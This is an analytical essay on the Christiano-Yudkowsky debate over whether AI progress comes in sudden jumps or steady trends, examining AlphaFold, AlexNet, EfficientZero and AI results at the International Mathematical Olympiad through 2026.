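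AlphaFold 2 was a new design. DeepMind described a network that keeps two sets of information, one about related sequences and one about pairs of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each to improve the other. It uses attention, a technique from language processing that lets a network learn which parts of its input matter most for each step. Earlier programs gave the network summary statistics about the related sequences instead of the sequences themselves. AlQuraishi thought using the sequences directly was the most important change, because the network could ignore misleading ones and find patterns involving more than two positions. This may be why AlphaFold 2 did well even on proteins with few known relatives.

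The second change was to train the whole system end to end. The first AlphaFold's network learned to predict distances, and a separate procedure then built the structure. AlphaFold 2's training program compared the final structure with the measured one and adjusted every part of the network to reduce the error. The last part of the network also worked on positions in three-dimensional space, so it could account for several distant parts of the chain coming together at once. The program could also start from the known structures of related proteins, though it did well without them.

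Most of these ideas had some precedent. AlQuraishi had built an end-to-end program, and John Ingraham and colleagues had built another at about the same time. Both used much less evolutionary information than the leading programs and couldn't compete with them. DeepMind developed these ideas further and made them work together, a task that suits a large team of specialists. A component test like AlphaGo's would show how much each idea contributed, but not whether a smaller team would have found the combination.

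### How quickly others caught up

After the 2018 round, DeepMind explained its method in enough detail for many groups to reproduce it right away. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington soon built a very similar program, trRosetta. By 2020 the best predictions from other groups on the hardest targets scored about 62, slightly above AlphaFold's 58 two years earlier. The rest of the field had caught up with the first AlphaFold in one round, which fits AlQuraishi's view that the ideas behind it were within reach.

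DeepMind disclosed much less in 2020, and AlQuraishi complained that its talk barely described the method. Even so, Baker's laboratory used the ideas DeepMind had outlined to build RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy by the summer of 2021. DeepMind published its full paper and several thousand lines of code at about the same time, some eight months after the first commentaries on its result, according to *AlphaFold 2 is here*. The code could run the trained network but not train a new one. In 2022 the OpenFold project, which AlQuraishi's group helped lead, released training code and a network it had trained from scratch to about AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

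So academic groups could build and train such a system within about two years of seeing that it was possible. As with the Go programs that followed AlphaGo Zero, this shows the resources needed to copy a system, not to develop the original. AlQuraishi made the same distinction when he wrote that most of what remained had become engineering, because researchers now knew that a solution existed.

The latest published results come from CASP16, in which 110 groups took part in 2024. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) that most methods, and nearly all the successful ones, used some version of AlphaFold. On single proteins, the best scores had hardly changed since 2022, probably because the best predictions already matched the measurements as closely as experimental error allows. The best entrant,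 Yang-Server, did slightly better than AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's newer program, mainly by preparing the related sequences more carefully. ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold 2, had the same median score as AlphaFold 3 but did badly on more targets.

Protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, are more informative because predictions of them can still improve. Their accuracy rose enormously between 2020 and 2022, when groups across the field applied AlphaFold's methods to them. It then rose only a little by 2024, and some of that gain may reflect easier targets. AlphaFold 3 was a modest improvement over AlphaFold 2. The field returned to small improvements once everyone could use the same method, though two rounds are too few to establish a new trend.

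Results for other molecules show how much progress depended on data. For RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that deep learning did no better than traditional methods, and that almost every prediction was poor unless a related structure was already known. They think this is mainly because far fewer RNA structures are available to learn from. By 2024, money and talent had not made up for that shortage. For small molecules bound to proteins, which matter in drug design, AlphaFold 3 comfortably beat every participating group, but only about half of its predictions were accurate enough for chemists to rely on.

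AlphaFold 3 also soon had open counterparts. DeepMind published it in May 2024 but at first made it available only through a web server. Later that year, the company Chai Discovery released Chai-1 and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1. Their developers considered both models comparable to AlphaFold 3 in accuracy. The OpenFold project has been working on its own version, OpenFold3, and is seeking access to drug companies' private structures to train it.

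### Two readings of the jump

In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold 2 as a leap that had shocked specialists "even after the previous shock of AlphaFold". He granted that its parts had precedents, but thought only DeepMind knew how to combine them into something so complicated without an earlier example to follow. AlQuraishi's reaction supports the claim about shock. He had followed the field for over a decade and wrote that he had never expected to see a scientific advance so rapid. The claim that only DeepMind could do it fits the 2020 results but was out of date within a year or two.

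Yudkowsky also noted that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing experiments, while the first AlphaFold was not. For the membrane protein, a model that scored 55 was almost useless for finishing the experiment, while one that scored 80 was enough to finish it. Over a few years, the models' usefulness to biologists can therefore change much more abruptly than their scores.

Christiano answered that he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how large the community working on it was, and he guessed that its value was fairly small. He said he would generally be surprised if research produced something worth much more than it had cost. If protein prediction had little commercial value, companies had little reason to invest in it, and a jump would not be surprising when one finally did.

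AlQuraishi's accounts partly support that guess. He expected little short-term effect on drug discovery, because most of the cost of a new drug comes in later stages, and many applications need greater accuracy or structures of proteins bound to drug molecules. But he also thought AlphaFold 2 might do for protein structures what DNA sequencing had done for genes, and he blamed drug companies' neglect of prediction on short-sightedness rather than a lack of value. DeepMind's project was also cheap by that industry's standards. If it took around 100 person-years, even a modest benefit to drug research could be worth more than the project cost.

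The two AlphaFolds fit the prior-effort argument to different degrees. The first was about 1.6 years ahead of the trend. It came from a well-organised newcomer that combined ideas competing groups already had in part, and those groups caught up by the next round. The second came from a team already in the field, used a substantially new method and beat forecasts that allowed for DeepMind's earlier pace. One can still call the field neglected in the sense that no other group had put a comparable team of engineers and scientists on the problem for four years. But someone who only counted researchers in 2018 would have called it well studied and had no reason to expect such a large jump.

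## What the argument predicts for crowded fields, and the objections

### Christiano's inference

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about AlphaGo because they disagree about the future. Yudkowsky takes the jump in Go as evidence that one AI system can suddenly pull far ahead of everything before it. Christiano thinks such a lead will be unlikely by the time AI is valuable enough to transform the economy. His reasoning in 2021 comes down to five statements:

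1. People can improve something more easily when little money has gone into it.
2. When a goal is obviously valuable, many people work towards it and try different approaches.
3. In fields with heavy spending, most progress is gradual on most measures.
4. AI that could transform the economy is obviously valuable, so spending on it will be heavy before anyone builds it.
5. An AlphaGo-sized lead is therefore unlikely at that point.

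The results in Go, chess and protein prediction show how progress responds to effort, but not whether investors will pay for the right work in time, which Christiano called a separate prediction. He put spending in 2021 at around $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on research into computer hardware, and expected it to reach trillions. A newcomer would then be "competing with an industry that has invested trillions in cumulative R&D".

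In the logarithmic model used earlier for DeepMind's staff, gains depend on doublings of effort. Even if all Go programmers had shared their work, DeepMind would have roughly doubled the total effort in Go. But in an industry that has already spent $1 trillion, a $10 billion project adds 1 per cent, or about one seventieth of a doubling.

Christiano said that a field doesn't need trillions of dollars to avoid a jump like AlphaGo's, because such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over from an individual programmer. Even then, he thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress. But he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. That would multiply cumulative spending by eleven, roughly as DeepMind did in Go if its rivals had shared nothing. A crowded field can therefore behave like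 a neglected one if its funding grows fast enough.

He also did not rule out an abrupt change. He gave about a 30 per cent chance that world output will double within one year before it has ever doubled within four years, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of something as extreme as Yudkowsky expects.

### Shulman's contrary sign

Carl Shulman sided with Christiano. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he wrote that software progress is smoother on measures that bigger industries use, and that AI Impacts' data had made him more confident of this. Elsewhere in the discussions, he argued from the law of large numbers that single discoveries mostly average out when thousands or millions of people contribute.

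Suppose a field's yearly progress is the sum of n independent advances whose sizes have a standard deviation equal to their mean. The typical departure from trend is then 1/√n of a year's progress, which is 50 per cent with four advances a year and 5 per cent with 400. But this only holds if no single advance can dominate the sum. A reader who commented on the discussions objected that the impact of discoveries is very unevenly distributed, so progress may still be quite jumpy even with many advances a year.

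Yudkowsky asked Shulman what would convince him that he was living in the world Yudkowsky describes. Shulman said that huge kinks in the graphs of loss (a measure of a model's errors) would, either for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest. The kinks would have to come from a local discovery rather than larger inputs, and the discovery would need to have a much bigger effect than the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

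Yudkowsky was surprised that his opponents would accept this as a test. He agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, and that they would become more likely as AI approached its final stages. But he declined to predict them for the next three years. He also doubted that a discovery had to be much bigger than the Transformer to make losses drop sharply.

Shulman's sign is useful because he named both a measure and a cause in advance. A kink alone would be weak evidence, because a company might just have spent far more. Christiano made this point about the language model GPT-3, which struck many people as a leap over GPT-2 but also cost about a hundred times as much. Applying the sign therefore requires records of compute and spending as well as scores. Christiano and Yudkowsky later made their own bet on competition mathematics.

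### Money in the field but not on the path

Yudkowsky's main reply was that a field can attract a great deal of money while the line of work that matters gets very little. People were spending heavily on transport when the Wright brothers built their aircraft, and on weapons when physicists built the first nuclear reactor. In each case the decisive project was an odd prototype outside the mainstream work. He described AlphaGo the same way. Companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about fifteen people was trying to build such a system with a large company's chips. He wrote that technical advances very often occur in "places where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap".

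Christiano answered by contrasting innovation with industry. He said innovations rarely have large effects at first, because "they start small and then become more industry-like as they scale up". Engineers had to make the Wrights' aircraft much better before it mattered, and he thought this was closely related to why so few people had worked on it. Ajeya Cotra added that the first flight was a jump in height flown, which almost nobody was trying to improve, but not in the cost of travelling a mile. Christiano thought that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was a typical industry by 2021, with new ideas increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size.

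He granted that the atomic bomb was an extreme case. But the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and he thought it took several more years and tens of billions more before the bomb clearly delivered more destruction per dollar. Shulman likewise dated the big gains in military power per dollar to the following decade, with the hydrogen bomb. He also linked the American lead to the country's wealth, which let it fund more projects than its rivals.

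Yudkowsky replied that even nuclear weapons surely look like business as usual on some graph. AI Impacts' results partly support him, because the bomb clearly broke the trend in power per weight but not in power per dollar. Power per dollar is probably the right measure for forecasting an industry, but power per weight was more relevant to a country facing a single bomber in 1945.

Christiano also expected warning before a new method takes over. A new technology usually starts out worse than the old one but improves faster, and eventually overtakes it. In a small field, nobody may notice the new technology before then, but in a large field people usually notice early and invest heavily. His examples included solar power, digital computers and cars. He made an exception for private projects. If a company puts twenty person-years into a system before announcing it, outsiders see a sudden jump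 even though the company's staff saw steady improvement.

Aviation fits both accounts. The first non-stop transatlantic flight came sixteen years after the Wrights' first flights, which was ample time for anyone watching aircraft to see it coming, but it came without warning for anyone watching only the speed records of ocean liners.

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments doesn't depend on investment. In an atomic pile, each generation of neutrons produces k times as many in the next, so n generations multiply their number by kⁿ. After ten thousand generations, a k of 0.999 leaves less than a ten-thousandth of the original number, while a k of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. Spreading money more evenly across nuclear research would not have made the change at the k = 1 threshold more gradual, and Yudkowsky expects a similar threshold when AI systems can improve themselves.

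Christiano replied that an AI that could improve itself explosively in a month would come before one that could do so in a day, probably years before. He also noted that physics gave strong, specific reasons to expect nuclear weapons to be exceptional, and he thought nobody had offered comparable reasons for AI. This disagreement is about how intelligence works, so evidence about spending can't settle it.

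### Opportunities that investors miss

Christiano's forecast also requires investors to recognise valuable work. Yudkowsky doubted that they would, drawing on the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovators depend on "secrets", things that people could know but mostly don't. He argued that in Christiano's scenario no such secret can remain about the path to advanced AI, and nobody could spend $1 billion on the key approach before someone else had spent $100 million on it. He wrote that the world had shown no such foresight before Covid-19, when nobody had vaccine factories ready. In his view, even stock markets, which have far more participants than AI research, had reacted late to the pandemic.

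His example within AI was machine translation. He thought it could create enormous economic value but guessed that only about 300 programmers worked on it worldwide. He supposed that most of them were applying existing techniques to another language or looking for a 1.2 per cent gain to publish. He believed people could keep overlooking such an opportunity for an arbitrarily long time.

Christiano claimed that speculative investment rises with the stakes, so surprises get milder as a field becomes more valuable. He didn't claim that investors notice everything. He thought ten competent people might well outperform Google Translate, but wanted to know the revenue and staffing before deciding how much that would surprise him. He also asked why a total upset should be about 50 per cent likely for transformative AI but less than 10 per cent likely for translation. If investors generally miss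 such opportunities, upsets should be common in ordinary fields too.

Shulman answered that historical trends already include a normal amount of folly. He pointed out that he had correctly bet on unusually fast vaccine approval and distribution because demand was so high. But one of his examples of folly supports Yudkowsky's argument. Shulman wrote that, over the previous decade, companies had failed to scale up neural networks to the point where money was the limit. If a whole industry leaves such an opportunity open, the first company to take it can quickly increase its spending many times over. Christiano himself would expect faster change in that situation.

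Yudkowsky pointed out that leads persist even where competitors invest billions. The chipmaker TSMC was ahead of its rivals in manufacturing, and Christiano estimated that Nvidia sold graphics processors for ten times their cost. Christiano expected competition to erode that markup, though he admitted losing a similar bet against Nvidia's shares over the previous year. Nvidia still dominated the market for AI chips in 2026, so competition can take much longer to remove a lead than he expected. But a lasting lead is different from a discontinuity, because a company can stay two years ahead of its rivals for a decade while its products improve steadily.

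Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet because each thought his own view fitted ordinary events. Yudkowsky compared the dispute to a portfolio, saying that most weeks are uneventful even in a world with sudden jumps, so Christiano would gain a little evidence in most weeks and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two. A few selected cases can't settle the dispute, but they can show where each view is weak.

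### AlexNet

AlexNet is the most awkward case for a resource-based explanation. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Contestants trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each program could then offer five labels for a new photograph, and its error rate was the share of new photographs for which all five were wrong.

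| Year | Entry | Error rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner, from NEC and the University of Illinois | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Winner, from Xerox | 25.8 |
| 2012 | Runner-up | 26.2 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3 |
| 2013 | Winner | 11.7 |
| 2014 | Winner, from Google | 6.7 |
| 2015 | Winner, from Microsoft | 3.6 |

The Toronto team trained its network in five or six days on two graphics cards made for gamers. That is about 11 GPU-days, compared with 1,450 for the original AlphaGo. Image recognition was an established academic field, and companies had helped to win both earlier rounds. The large gain therefore came from a group with fewer resources than some of its rivals. (AlexNet's best entry also used extra ImageNet photographs for training, but without them its error rate was still only 16.4 per cent.)

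AI Impacts compared AlexNet with the two earlier rounds and found no discontinuity of ten years or more in the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. Based on the winners' scores in the table, AlexNet was 3.4 years ahead of trend on the error rate, 4.9 on the logarithm and 7.1 on the inverse.

All three figures are based on a single year of earlier progress. The runner-up in 2012 did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the rest of the field had improved by only about one point a year since 2010. At that rate, AlexNet's 10.9-point lead over the runner-up equals about eleven years of progress. AI Impacts' result is therefore correct for its baseline, but it is weak evidence that the field was progressing smoothly.

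Yudkowsky's point about money fits this case well. Convolutional networks, the type AlexNet used, dated from the 1980s, and suitable graphics cards cost a few hundred dollars each. Any of the companies in the field could have paid for the project, but the established groups had mostly invested in other methods. Shulman counted the move to graphics processors as one of the unusually favourable moments when milestones are more likely, though he thought most milestones come at other times.

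Christiano called AlexNet a prototype that changed people's views very quickly. The later scores fit his description of an innovation turning into an industry. The winning error rate fell by about 9 per cent from 2010 to 2011, and by an average of about 38 per cent a year in the three years after AlexNet, as large companies adopted the method. Researchers could follow that faster trend, but anyone extrapolating the old one in 2011 would have been badly wrong by 2015, even though no single step clearly reached AI Impacts' threshold. The commenter who questioned Shulman's averaging expected this pattern, in which a new idea changes the rate of progress more than it changes the current score.

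### EfficientZero

In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a case "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". A small group had published EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each. It built on DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a game's rules for itself. EfficientZero's mean and median scores were 2.7 and 2.8 times the previous best. DeepMind had worked on Atari for years, so a small team seemed to have overtaken a rich laboratory.

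Yudkowsky himself pointed out that a ratio of scores is a poor measure of the size of an advance. He wanted to know how much more play the older programs would need to reach the same level. The writer Gwern Branwen extended a graph from a paper and estimated about four times as much. Yudkowsky wrote to the EfficientZero paper's first author, who answered that the team hadn't tested this systematically because the longer runs were too expensive.

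Christiano guessed that the preceding two years had brought a fourfold and then a twofold improvement, an average of one and a half doublings a year. EfficientZero's fourfold gain equals 1.3 years of progress at that rate, which put it about four months ahead of trend. Yudkowsky thought that a tenfold gain in efficiency could support a jumpy path to advanced AI. But on this benchmark, even a tenfold gain would have been only 1.2 years ahead of trend, because earlier progress was so fast. In fields that improve this quickly, a jump equal to only a few years of progress can be a large practical change.

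The benchmark was also less crowded than it looked. The previous record for learning from so little play belonged to SPR, a program from a much smaller academic group, rather than to MuZero. SPR learned to predict how its own internal description of the game would change, which gave it more information from each frame than predicting rewards alone. EfficientZero combined that idea with MuZero's tree search, and Christiano thought academics would have expected the combination to do well if they had been willing to build it.

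Before the facts were clear, Christiano said it would count against his argument if DeepMind had put in at least as much effort as the new team and failed. In that case, he would have given a project of that size only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of making big progress. Later the same day he found a new DeepMind paper that used a similar method but tested it on harder environments and was barely concerned with learning Atari quickly. Beth Barnes, another participant, reported that, according to a friend at DeepMind, researchers there had tried the idea earlier, found it didn't help with their goals at the time, and dropped it for a while.

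Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked why the argument had continued once the estimate was only fourfold. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have stopped there, because a fourfold gain over two years is normal for software, and he conceded the point to Christiano. He said he had been mistaken partly because exciting results tend to look bigger than they are. But he still objected that if DeepMind had neglected this benchmark for two years, a laboratory could equally neglect the line of research that leads to advanced AI.

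Christiano accepted that his forecast depends on this not happening. He expected anything close to transformative AI to be at least a thousand times less neglected than learning Atari games from two hours of play. He also ranked fields in between, from most to least neglected: language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. On that scale, image recognition in 2012 was still a fairly small field, which would make AlexNet a weaker counterexample.

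### Where a field begins and ends

Putting AlexNet's field low on the scale is reasonable, but it also shows how easily someone could rescue the argument after any jump, as the same commenter objected. When a small company beats large ones, a defender can say that it alone was working on its particular problem, so the problem was uncrowded. If a new technique produced a huge advance in AI, the defender could call that technique a field of its own. The table applies the two descriptions to the cases in this dispute.

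| Case | Description that makes it crowded | Description that makes it uncrowded |
|---|---|---|
| Wright brothers, 1903 | Flight, including balloons and airships | Aircraft heavier than air |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Image recognition | Large neural networks for photographs |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Software, or AI in general | Go programs |
| EfficientZero, 2021 | Learning to play Atari games | Learning them from two hours of play |

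One reply to the commenter was that the choice of boundary should matter, because progress in a narrow field is jumpier when there are fewer advances to average out. That is a good reason to expect jumpiness to vary between fields, but it doesn't settle which boundary to use for a forecast. Another reply was to look at every attempt, not just the winners. If new companies as a group, failures included, earned 100 per cent a year while the rest of the economy earned 5 per cent, investors would clearly be overlooking opportunities. If the new companies earned 10 per cent, their occasional big successes would be a normal reward for risk.

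Christiano's own answer was to look at the task. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technique suddenly overtook the best existing methods on something people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. He said such cases happen but account for a minority of progress. Under this rule, the field consists of everyone trying to improve the same result, whatever technique they use. AlexNet then counts as a surprise from within the established field of image recognition, while AlphaGo belongs to computer Go, which was a small field.

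People must also have been trying to improve at the task before the jump. Otherwise a critic could find a discontinuity almost at will by picking a measure nobody was competing on, such as height flown.

Even with a clear boundary, cause and effect may run the other way: the commenter suggested that steady progress may attract people. A field that offers many small, profitable improvements has room for more researchers than one that advances through a few great insights. Crowded fields would then progress more smoothly on average even if adding people had no effect on smoothness. Separating the two explanations would require finding cases in which money arrived for reasons unrelated to how steadily the field was advancing, such as a prize or a change in fashion, and checking whether the jumps then became smaller.

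### Measures to fix in advance

A forecaster can avoid redefining the field after the next result by recording beforehand how crowded it is. The simplest figure is the number of funded teams, which could include every group with at least five full-time people working on the chosen measure. Go had almost none in early 2015 apart from DeepMind, whose work was not yet public. Groups that submit the output of the same program, as many did for one target in the 2020 protein contest, should count as one.

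Spending should be compared with what the largest plausible entrant could bring. If C is the effort that the existing leaders can draw on and B is what the entrant could add over the next few years, the number of doublings is

d = log₂(1 + B ÷ C)

The next table uses the rough person-year assumptions from the earlier sections, but replaces the advance estimates with the amounts the new teams added.

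| Case | Existing effort | New effort | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, if programmers shared everything | 72 person-years | 70 person-years | 1.0 |
| Go, if they shared nothing | 7 person-years | 70 person-years | 3.5 |
| Protein structure, if groups shared everything | 4,000 person-years | 100 person-years | 0.04 |
| Protein structure, if they shared nothing | 200 person-years | 100 person-years | 0.6 |
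| $10 billion project in a trillion-dollar industry | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 0.01 |
| Christiano's case of exploding investment | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 3.5 |

This measure correctly predicts a larger jump in Go than in protein prediction, but it underestimates AlphaFold's jump. AlphaGo Zero was about eleven years ahead of trend. If each doubling were worth the same number of years in both fields, DeepMind's effort on proteins should have put AlphaFold between 0.4 and 1.9 years ahead. The two versions of AlphaFold were together about 5.4 years ahead on the most reasonable baseline. For AlexNet, the measure predicts almost no jump, because three people added very little to the effort already spent on image recognition.

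B is the hardest number to set in advance. Google could have outspent nearly any academic field in 2015, so using its whole research budget as B would make almost every problem look neglected. A better estimate is the size of the projects that large companies already run on problems of similar value. For Go in 2014, that might have meant a team of about twenty people and a few hundred processors.

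When several funded teams are competing, the time that the second-best team usually needs to match the leader is a more useful measure than the performance gap between them. This time can also be compared across fields that measure performance in different units. The performance gap is easy to observe but misleading by itself, because two hobbyists can be as evenly matched as two large companies. In DeepMind's 2015 tournament, Crazy Stone led Zen by only 41 Elo points, although one or two people had written each program.

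A forecaster could combine these figures into a test. Suppose at least five funded teams compete on a measure, no plausible entrant could add more than a tenth of a doubling, and the second-best team usually catches up within a year. Christiano's argument then implies that a ten-year jump is very unlikely. If a team made one without an unusual rise in spending, that would support Yudkowsky in much the same way as Shulman's sign. The cutoffs are arbitrary, but publishing them before the result prevents anyone from adjusting them to fit it.

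## Competition mathematics and research-level problem sets

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded one forecast in writing before the outcome was known. It was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students write full proofs for six problems over two days, each worth up to seven points. Christiano published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8 per cent chance that an AI would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16 per cent. Christiano also gave less than a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those contests.

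The AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. These conditions came from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for such a test, but neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano insisted on its rule that developers publish their program beforehand. Yudkowsky had once mentioned the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet on an AI built before the contest.

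Christiano scored the bet in bits. The forecaster who gave the actual outcome a higher probability gains the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit from a gold medal, while Christiano would gain log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit, from four years without one.

Christiano initially gave gold a 4 per cent chance, but raised his estimate after going through ten past contests and imagining how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do. Gold looked unlikely in four of them, difficult but possible in another four, and possible in two, partly because solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough. He also considered whether a laboratory would try. He thought a serious effort by DeepMind or OpenAI would probably earn at least an honourable mention and had a reasonable chance of bronze. The publicity might then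 motivate a larger effort to win gold.

He wrote in advance that the result would say little about crowded fields, because investment in theorem proving "has historically been low" and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Nobody can accuse him of redefining the field after he lost. But the remark sits awkwardly with his 8 per cent, since his own argument predicts that a large team can make a jump on a neglected problem. His forecast is really a product:

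P(gold) = P(serious effort) × P(gold, given a serious effort)

If he thought there was a 50 per cent chance of a serious effort, he was giving such an effort only a 16 per cent chance of gold. The argument about neglect identifies problems on which a jump is possible, but it can't be used to estimate either probability, because it doesn't show whether anyone will pay for the attempt or how hard the problem will turn out to be.

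Other forecasters' estimates varied widely. In late 2021, Metaculus users gave the Grand Challenge about an 8 per cent chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039, though some may have overlooked the rule about publishing the program. Early traders on the Manifold market for the bet put the chance of gold between 40 and 58 per cent.

### The MATH benchmark

Few researchers in 2021 were trying to improve scores on tests of automated theorem proving. By early 2022 OpenAI had a program that could solve many problems from American school contests and two from Olympiads. More groups worked on language models. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced a new test for these models, with 12,500 problems from high-school competitions in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. A model has to produce only the final answer, which a program compares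 with the correct one, so MATH answers are much easier to score than Olympiad proofs.

The best model initially scored about 7 per cent on the MATH dataset. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the dataset's creators, commissioned forecasts in summer 2021. The forecasters expected scores of about 13 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by June 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50 per cent in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast.

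Google's published scores for Minerva show how much some of the causes contributed. Google started with PaLM, a general language model that scored 8.8 per cent, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, which raised the score to 33.6 per cent. The developers then had Minerva answer each problem many times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 50.3 per cent. Targeted training accounted for about 60 per cent of the 41.5-point gain, and the extra compute at runtime for the rest.

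Minerva's extra training used only about 3 per cent as much text as PaLM's original training. This small, targeted effort produced a large gain, but only because Google had already built the general model. Counting only the mathematical work would understate the effort behind Minerva, while counting all of PaLM would overstate it, because Google built PaLM for many other tasks as well.

### Programs built for the Olympiad

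In January 2024, DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a system that handles only geometry. Its deduction engine uses fixed rules to work out everything that follows from a figure. If the engine can't solve the problem, a language model proposes an extra point or line and the engine tries again. The developers had no large collection of human proofs to train on, so they generated 100 million artificial examples. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems. The best earlier program, based on an algebraic technique called Wu's method, had solved 10.

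That comparison made the gain look larger than it was. A few months later, another group found that Wu's method could solve 15 of the problems, and 21 when combined with a deduction engine but no language model. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27, above the average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. AlphaGeometry was therefore four problems ahead of simpler methods, rather than fifteen. Nobody had worked hard enough on those methods to learn how good they were, so neglect of the field had lowered the baseline as well as slowed progress.

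AlphaProof, DeepMind's next program, covers other branches of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million written problems into Lean, then applied AlphaZero's approach. The program searches for a proof, Lean checks it, and each verified proof becomes a training example. For a difficult contest problem, AlphaProof also trained on variations of that problem until it found a proof.

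At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved one. Together they earned 28 points, one short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while the contest allows nine hours. Yudkowsky would therefore not have won the bet even if the systems had scored one more point.

Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements. This fits an earlier warning from a jury member of another mathematics contest, in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He expected that dedicated programs could solve geometry problems and many problems in algebra and number theory without coming close to solving the hardest ones in combinatorics. He thought such a program might have scored 35 points in 2015.

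### Gold in 2025 and full marks in 2026

OpenAI and DeepMind won gold in 2025 with a different kind of model, the reasoning model. This is a language model that developers train to work through many steps before answering, largely by rewarding correct results. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, and both solved five of the six problems for 35 points. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that this was exactly the threshold for gold.

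Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, credited general advances in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and runtime compute, not methods specific to the Olympiad. The core team said it had three people and had worked towards the contest for about two months. DeepMind gave its model more targeted help, including extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and general advice on Olympiad problems. The model also explored several lines of argument at once.

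Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet, but his forecast about the hardest problem held up. Under his rule, the hardest problem is normally the sixth, but it is the third if the sixth is geometry, or if the third is combinatorics and the sixth is algebra. The last condition applied in 2024, so AlphaProof's solution to the sixth problem didn't count, and AlphaProof didn't solve the third. In 2025 the hardest problem was the sixth, which both OpenAI's and DeepMind's models missed.

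The table shows how the scores developed and who graded them.

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Gold threshold | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Two mathematicians whom DeepMind asked |
| 2025 | OpenAI's reasoning model | 35 | 35 | Three former medallists whom OpenAI asked |
| 2025 | DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | The Olympiad's own graders |
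| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | 29 | The Olympiad's organisers, according to press reports |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 | 29 | AI agents based on Claude |

The evidence for the 2026 scores varies in quality. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced their full marks themselves. According to Xiaohongshu, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a time limit, and sent their solutions to the organisers for grading. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks.

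Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, tested the other four models himself. Jurnalul reports that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded these solutions, and one of the four models was Anthropic's. An automatic grader may also accept a proof with a gap that an Olympiad judge would catch. These four scores are therefore weaker evidence than the two that reportedly went through official grading.

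The best scores rose by seven points, or one problem, in each of the two years. By AI Impacts' formula, the 2026 result was zero years ahead of trend. But two increases are too few to establish a trend, and the 2024 systems had far more time per problem. Any further jump would also be impossible to measure beyond a perfect score, since a model that could solve much harder problems would still earn 42.

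### Two routes and the argument about neglect

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof fit the prior-effort argument well. DeepMind assigned specialists to a problem that few people were working on, gave them much more computing power than earlier projects had used, and came within a point of a gold medal in a few years. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky over EfficientZero, Christiano said that to judge how surprising a jump is, he would need to know how fast earlier progress had been, how many people had worked on earlier projects, how many work on the new one, and how closely each group aimed at the measure in question. For AlphaProof, the number of people on the old and new projects and the aims of each group all make a jump less surprising.

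OpenAI's result in 2025 fits the pattern less easily. Three people worked for two months, or half a person-year in total. Even if all earlier work on Olympiad programs had come to only 50 person-years, an illustrative figure, they would have added about 0.01 doublings of effort. By that count there should have been no jump. But they drew on a model that OpenAI had built at great expense for many kinds of work. A count of specialists leaves out most of that investment, just as it leaves out the image recognition research behind the residual networks in AlphaGo Zero.

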